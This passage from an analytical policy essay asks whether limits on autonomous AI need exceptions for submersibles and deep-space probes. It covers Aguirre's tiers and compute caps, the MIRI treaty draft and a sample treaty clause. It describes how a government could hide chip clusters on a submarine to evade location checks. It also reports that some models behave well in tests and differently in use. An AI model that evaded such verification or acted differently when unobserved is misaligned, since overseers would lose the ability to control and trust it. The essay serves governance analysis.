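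In deep water, where the vehicle could not measure its speed against the seabed, an undetected current of 0.1 metres per second would carry it 86 kilometres in ten days. A 100-kilometre square is too small to leave a margin for that much drift, so the vehicle would need another source of position, such as a seabed map or a satellite fix. Without one, the operators could order the vehicle to stay within an area but could not rely on it to do so.

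#### Attacking the wrong vessel

The effects of a weapon become harder to predict as it meets more ships. If *q* is the chance that the vehicle mistakes a protected vessel for an enemy submarine at each encounter, and it has *n* such encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose the vehicle makes one such mistake in a thousand encounters and meets ten protected vessels a day. The chance of a wrongful attack is about 1 per cent on a one-day patrol and 9.5 per cent on a ten-day patrol. In a remote area with one encounter a day, the chance over ten days falls to about 1 per cent. The limits on duration and area therefore reduce the opportunities for error, while a limit of two attacks caps the damage without preventing the first mistake.

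To be 95 per cent confident that a vehicle errs no more than once in a thousand encounters, a navy would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an error. The December draft calls for realistic simulations, which could supply many of these encounters, but their value depends on how well they reproduce the noise of real ships in real water. The US directive requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt. It leaves a senior official to set the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, with the caution that minimising failures does not mean never attacking.

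Even a vehicle that recognised submarines perfectly could not always tell whose they were. Russia, India and Iran, for example, all operate Kilo-class submarines. If one of these countries were at war and another neutral, the vehicle's operators would need to keep it out of the neutral navy's waters or remove that class from its target list.

#### Orders that have gone out of date

If the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on the third day, the vehicle would keep hunting for another seven. The US directive would still require its operators to use it in line with the rules of engagement, but they could not send it the new rules. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive includes, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. An automatic cut-off might satisfy that wording where the vehicle can detect its own fault. It would not help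 in a ceasefire, because the vehicle would be behaving as its operators had intended.

Time limits can shorten this exposure. A vehicle that disarmed after three days would have stopped hunting by the ceasefire, but its patrol would also have been much shorter.

The navy could also bring the vehicle up once a day to within reach of a very low frequency broadcast, which could carry a short coded order to disarm. After a ceasefire, the order would then reach the vehicle within about one day, instead of up to ten. The vehicle could also disarm itself after missing three broadcasts in a row, a threshold that would protect the patrol against brief jamming.

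A navy might well accept ten days of silence because coming up to listen would use battery power and make the vehicle easier to find. Under an ice shelf the vehicle might be unable to hear a broadcast, but in open water the navy would be choosing that silence.

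## Whether tool-only limits need an exception

The US directive on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed vehicles, and the Geneva elements apply only to weapons. Tool-only limits would restrict AI itself, so they could apply to a research submersible that neither text covers. Whether these limits need an exception for the sea and space depends on what they forbid, which varies widely between drafts.

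Three machines are fair test cases for whether tool-only limits need an exception. The first is a survey vehicle like Ran or ALR-4, which follows a planned route and responds to obstacles and faults by itself. The second is an armed vehicle that carries two torpedoes and hunts submarines for ten days while out of contact with its operators. The third is the proposed deep-space probe to Neptune and its moon Triton, which would steer towards a plume without waiting for instructions from Earth.

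### A ban on independent action

The simplest limit would forbid an AI system from taking any action that a person has not approved at the time. All three machines would break this limit. The survey vehicle would do so the first time it corrected its rudder after leaving acoustic range. Self-driving cars and Starlink's collision avoidance would break it too.

One advantage of this draft is that an inspector can cut the link and watch whether the machine carries on, without judging how capable or general its software is. The draft also answers a question in *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, which asks whether control is meaningful when a person supervises a fleet of autonomous drones but cannot intervene in real time. The institute wants designers to build military systems that people can oversee and intervene in. That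 is a reasonable demand for armed drones, but nobody could meet it for a submersible under an ice shelf.

Under this draft, work in the deep sea and deep space would need an exception or have to stop. But Aguirre does not propose such a ban, and the other plans discussed below do not include one.

### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre sorts AI systems by how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and capability) they have to a strong degree. The requirements increase with the number of strong properties. Several requirements involve a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

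| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | One property | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Two properties | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
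| 4 | Any system above his computation caps | Forbidden | Forbidden |

By his definitions, a system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions in the real world without much oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A strongly general system can do tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and learn new ones. Strong capability means matching human experts at whatever the system does best.

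Like a self-driving car, the survey vehicle is strong in autonomy and weak in generality. It might also count as strong in capability if it held its track as well as an expert pilot, so it belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2. At worst, its operators would have to register it and get a safety case approved. The strictest part of the plan would make developers of systems strong in all three properties liable for harm even without proof of fault. Narrow systems such as the survey vehicle and self-driving cars would stay under ordinary liability.

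Approval is supposed to come from national authorities wherever people can use the system, but the high seas and Neptune have no such authority, and governments dispute who has authority in Antarctica. A drafter could assign approval to the country that operates or launches the vehicle, which would fix this problem in the procedure without exempting anyone.

The armed vehicle is narrow as well, so the tiers would treat it much like the survey vehicle. Aguirre says some dangerous uses should bring extra scrutiny, and gives the example of an expert virology system. A drafter could add weapons. In Tier 2 the navy would have to show that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. Because the vehicle is built to sink submarines, that test would make sense only for unintended harm, such as an attack on a protected vessel. Aguirre wants guarantees to consist of a probability and a reason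 to believe it, and the navy could supply both only after thousands of realistic trials.

The probe to Triton has a limited set of tasks and would probably fall in Tier 2. Its designers also hope to build a spacecraft that forms hypotheses and adapts to what it finds, which would be closer to generality. Their proposed mission to the Oort cloud would set its own goals, so it might be strong in all three properties and need the kill switch. A command to switch it off would take more than eleven days to reach the cloud's inner edge. The plan sets no time limit for the switch to work, so a regulator could accept the delay or require an onboard timer, though only the timer would work under an ice shelf.

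### A cap on computation

Aguirre also proposes caps on the computation that AI systems perform. His starting figures are 10²⁷ total operations behind any output, including training, and 10²⁰ operations per second while the system runs. The caps would apply whether or not a person is in contact with the machine.

No submersible or spacecraft could approach the running limit. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so reaching the limit would take about 100,000 of them. At 700 watts each, they would draw 70 megawatts. The generator on the Perseverance rover supplies about 110 watts, too little to run one chip.

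Narrow systems are also far below the limit on total computation. No AI system had reached 10²⁷ operations when the plan came out in March 2025, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to build the language model GPT-4. All three test machines would pass, so this draft needs no exception, but it also would not restrict the armed vehicle.

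The counting rules could still affect what engineers put on board. Engineers often make a small model by training it on the output of a large one, and the plan adds the large model's training to the small model's total. A language model reduced to fit inside a submersible could therefore exceed the cap even if it runs on a single chip. The plan would also count a large model's total toward any code that model wrote, unless a person had changed the code significantly.

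A stricter version would affect some vehicles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval above 10²². It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The draft would also keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, for example within 12 hours of an international airport.

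Sixteen such chips draw about 11 kilowatts, more than a survey vehicle or a probe is likely to have available. A crewed submarine could carry them, and perhaps an extra-large uncrewed vehicle could too, but neither could receive inspectors while submerged. The draft allows special permission for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but that permission covers training runs and does not relax the rule on where chips may be located.

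| Draft | Survey vehicle | Armed vehicle | Deep-space probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on independent action | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Aguirre's tiers | Allowed, Tier 1 or 2 | Allowed, Tier 1 or 2, unless weapons bring extra scrutiny | Allowed, probably Tier 2; Tier 3 if it becomes general |
| Aguirre's caps | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scher and colleagues' limits | Allowed | Allowed, unless it carries a large chip cluster | Allowed |

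### Narrow and military systems in other plans

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is more restrictive. Aguirre endorses it and says it would channel all frontier AI development through a single international body. starship006 (2024), a blogger who finds the plan's conditions costly and likely to be unpopular, lists four of them. Three would prohibit AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and "unbounded" AI. The fourth would keep AI below superhuman level at general tasks, but would not restrict narrow systems, however good they are at one job.

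A ControlAI brief defines unbounded systems as those without a safety case showing that they will not use dangerous capabilities. As the brief explains it, the rule on breaking out would stop systems from reaching external networks, even with permission, if the regulator thought the access unsafe. A submersible out of contact would easily comply with that rule because it has no network to reach.

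The ban on AI improving AI could be a bigger problem for a deep-space probe. In a discussion of *A Narrow Path*, a co-author explains that the ban covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write, so it does not cover a behaviour tree like NOC's. A commenter objected that the definition still covers nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. A probe that retrained its own image-recognition software on the way to Neptune might break the ban.

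The plan's published summary has no separate rule for armed forces. The plan aims to stop states as well as private groups from building uncontrolled AI, so a general military exemption would defeat much of its purpose. A separate treaty proposal, announced in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, would ideally cover both civilian and military models.

Aguirre makes no exemption for the military either. The Future of Life Institute, which he directs, proposes additional rules for weapons. In its response to a US Senate plan on AI, it asked Congress to keep nuclear launch systems separate from the Pentagon's network for linking sensors and commanders. If the tool-only limits exempted armed vehicles, those weapons rules would be the only restraint on them.

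### The case for writing an exception

Supporters of an exception can point to how broadly these texts define AI. Scher and colleagues include systems that act in the physical world and work under unpredictable conditions, which describes Ran. They concede that the definition may be too broad. That breadth does little harm in their draft, which restricts training, chips and research, but a legislature could copy the definition into a rule on independent action. The University of Gothenburg would then depend on a regulator's goodwill for each dive.

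Another reason to give long missions written protection is that the limits may change during the flight. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. Their draft would let the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without further approval. If regulators cut a limit of 10²⁴ operations by two-thirds every year to match the trend, it would be below 10¹⁹ by the end of an eleven-year cruise to Uranus. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow the trend, but mission planners could not be sure that they would. An update during the flight might break a rule on new training, though the software already on the spacecraft would not.

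There is also a political case for an exception. Scher and colleagues accept that militarily powerful countries will join an agreement only if it suits their security interests. A navy that expects its opponents to use armed vehicles out of contact may refuse any treaty that might prohibit its own, and a treaty without the main naval powers would achieve little.

The main objection is that an exception for the sea or space would cover far more than these arguments require. A university needs permission for a vehicle to steer round ice, but an exemption for everything under water would also allow a general system, which the limits exist to prevent. Developers would train that system in a data centre on land, where they have continuous contact with it, and could copy it to other machines. A copy on Earth would not be harmless, even if the system were harmless four billion kilometres away.

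The political argument is harder to answer, because a treaty needs signatures. But governments that want to protect armed vehicles could openly agree to do so in the rules on weapons, as they have begun to in Geneva, and leave the limits on general systems intact.

### The case for leaving it out

Drafters who follow Aguirre can argue that the definition of a narrow system makes an exception unnecessary. The definition covers systems designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. A vehicle that meets it gets lighter treatment whether it operates in the Baltic, under Antarctica or on a motorway, so nobody has to decide where the special domain begins. A computation cap is simpler still, since operators could show compliance with an estimate of the computation used.

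This works as long as vehicles remain narrow, but engineers have reasons to make them more general. The language model that replans routes in the LASSA project could do many unrelated things, although the vehicle itself only travels from place to place. A regulator would have to decide whether "the system" means the vehicle or the model inside it.

Aguirre himself expects mixed designs. He suggests that developers with a fixed computation budget might spend half on general training and half on making the model very good at a narrow range of tasks. Such a model would be extremely useful under an ice shelf, where nobody can supply the common sense that the software lacks. But it might also be strong in all three properties and so face Tier 3 requirements.

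Opponents of an exception therefore have to accept that some vehicles would work without the best available software, and that a few might be lost as a result. That seems acceptable for now, because research vehicles have completed long missions with human-written scripts and rules. It would be harder to accept for a probe to the Oort cloud, but no such mission is close to launch, and governments could revisit the question before one is.

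### Permission by function

A middle course is to list what a machine may do without approval, and within what limits. The table of functions for underwater vehicles gives a starting list: steering, avoiding obstacles and the first response to a fault. People would set mission limits before departure.

This approach does not depend on the sea or space having a special status, so a car or a mine-inspection robot could operate under the same permission. It also resembles what Aguirre asks of tools in general, which is that people keep the important decisions and that guarantees limit what an autonomous system can do.

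Some of his proposed controls could enforce the limits while a vehicle is out of contact. Chips could require a licence for a set amount of computation and stop when it ran out. He imagines a remote authority renewing the licence in small steps. That would not work under water, but an operator could load enough for a ten-day dive before the vehicle leaves. Engineers would need to apply the licence only to higher functions, such as choosing what to survey, so that a vehicle whose licence expired could still steer home.

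Critics can reply that the scope of a function is vague. "Avoiding obstacles" could cover dodging a patrol boat, and "responding to a fault" could cover disabling whatever caused it. In Geneva, Turkey's delegate grouped self-protection with navigation. A list of functions also goes out of date, and a mission that finds something unexpected may need a function that isn't on it.

Those are good reasons to define each function by the physical action it permits. "Change course, speed or depth to avoid a collision" is much harder to interpret broadly than "protect the vehicle". A more serious gap is that a list of permitted actions does not limit what the software is able to do, so a general system could run in a vehicle and comply with the list by only steering. The list has to come with a rule against general systems on board.

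### How an exception could spread

#### Loss of contact happens everywhere

An exception for places where "communications are denied" would also apply on land and in the air, where an opponent can jam a vehicle's or drone's signals. An operator can cut communications by choice too, for example by ordering a submarine to keep silent. If that qualified, any military could bring any machine under the exception by switching off its radio. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), writing in the Texas National Security Review, compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology whose breadth makes it difficult to control. The same software can run in a submersible or an aircraft, so a permission for one is easy to extend to the other.

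#### General models on board

Suppliers could use an exception to get a general system approved for a narrow job, such as piloting a submersible. A ControlAI brief for US policymakers describes how, under rules that treat each industry separately, a company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one specific use.

Militaries are already interested in such models. Project Ploughshares describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses AI agents to help commanders plan operations. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons that use AI for targeting may be unreliable in unfamiliar environments and may weaken human oversight. Both problems are worse when a weapon is out of contact with its operators. Project Ploughshares also notes that some models appear to comply during tests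 and then behave differently in use. This is a particular problem for submerged vehicles, whose operators have little except test results to rely on.

#### What inspectors can see

Satellite images can show how many missile tubes a submarine in port has, but not what its software does. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, finds that international controls on technologies such as the internet and automation have been less binding than controls on weapons that do physical damage. That favours limits on things inspectors can physically check, such as the number of torpedoes or a timer that disarms them.

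Aguirre suggests checking a chip's location by timing its signed replies to messages, since no signal travels faster than light. A submerged chip cannot reply, so an inspector would have to either treat the missing reply as a violation or ignore it. An exemption for submarines would require inspectors to ignore missing replies.

A government could take advantage of that. On the performance figures that Scher and colleagues use, 1,000 H100 chips would take about 12 days to reach their banned level of 10²⁴ operations. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and draw 700 kilowatts, a small share of what a nuclear submarine's reactor produces. There is no evidence that anyone plans to do this, and a hidden site on land would be easier to build and cool. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that its agreement recognises a right to targeted attacks on facilities developing superintelligence,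 and a government that feared such an attack might value a site that moves.

Nuclear testing offers a precedent. According to Scher and colleagues, the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests left out underground ones because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their testing underground and continued for more than 25 years. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the development of new warheads.

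#### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act shows how wide an exemption can be when it depends on the user. ECNL (2022), a European organisation that works on civil society law, analysed a draft that exempted AI developed exclusively for military purposes. The draft could be read as defining those purposes in three ways, and ECNL found that the official explanation did not settle which one applied. The Act passed in 2024 still exempts military AI, and Aguirre criticises the exemption for limiting the Act's reach.

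This exemption does not require a navy to show that it has lost contact with a system. It covers the armed vehicle even on the surface with a perfect satellite link, and it also covers a military chatbot in an office. It does not cover the survey vehicle unless a navy owns it, although the survey vehicle has a stronger case for needing an exemption.

The draft did contain one useful rule, that the Act would apply again to a military system if someone used it for another purpose. A clause on lost contact could similarly end the permission when contact returned.

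### A sample clause

A narrow clause, for use with a limit that would otherwise forbid independent action, might read:

1. An uncrewed vehicle may act without a person's approval while distance, water, ice or rock prevents an exchange with its operator from finishing before the action is due. Jamming and silence ordered by the operator do not count. A vehicle that loses contact for those reasons may only avoid collisions, make itself safe and return.
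2. The permitted actions are steering, avoiding collisions, responding to faults from a list set beforehand, and choosing what to measure.
3. Before departure, a named person sets the area, the duration and the maximum number of each important action. A mechanism on board enforces these limits without an outside signal.
4. The vehicle carries no general system and no model derived from one.
5. This clause does not permit a vehicle to select a target for attack or release a weapon.
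6. The operator gives the inspecting authority a sealed copy of the software before departure, and the vehicle's log afterwards.
7. The clause lapses after five years unless the parties renew it.

The survey vehicle passes. If it never returns, as happened with Ran, the authority still has the sealed copy. Paragraph 4 would rule out using a language model as the planner, even under ice. The armed vehicle fails under paragraph 5, so any permission for it would have to come from the rules on weapons.

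Paragraph 7 draws on arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty, which had a fixed term of 15 years, and a later US–Russian agreement that the two countries extended for five years a month before it expired. Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended. The limits in such a treaty end when it lapses, but if paragraph 7 lapses, the limits it relaxes apply again in full, so a failure to agree would leave the stricter rule in place.

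The five-year limit in paragraph 7 is a mistake for the probe, because it could run out twice during an eleven-year cruise to Uranus. Paragraph 7 should apply only to vehicles that have not yet departed, and paragraph 6 should let a spacecraft that will never return send its log by radio.

#### Following a submarine

Suppose a navy sends an unarmed vehicle to follow a foreign submarine in international waters. The vehicle listens for the submarine's engines and turns whenever the submarine turns. It surfaces after three days and reports where the submarine went.

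The clause appears to permit this. Water blocks the link, and the submarine would be gone before an operator could reply. Following a sound is a way of choosing what to measure, much as the Tethys-type vehicle followed a boundary between fresher and saltier water. The software is narrow, and the navy can limit the area and the time. If the navy had ordered the vehicle not to use its modem, paragraph 1 would exclude it. The log would show whether the vehicle had tried to transmit.

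The consequences could still be serious, because a country with nuclear missiles on submarines depends on keeping them hidden and might take the pursuit as preparation for an attack. A drafter could leave the matter to naval diplomacy, since tool-only limits aim to prevent uncontrollable general systems and this vehicle is not one. It would be safer to add that a vehicle may not follow a crewed vessel under this clause. Scientists would lose little, because they follow water, animals and ice.

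If the unarmed vehicle sends the submarine's position by sound to a second vehicle that carries torpedoes, neither has clearly broken paragraph 5, because the first only took measurements and the second attacked a target it had received. To cover this case, the clause would need to treat vehicles that pass instructions or targets to each other as a single system.

Both amendments depend on paragraph 6, because only the software and the log would show what the vehicles had done. A navy is unlikely to hand either to a foreign inspector. It might accept a national inspector from outside the navy, but that would give other countries much less assurance.
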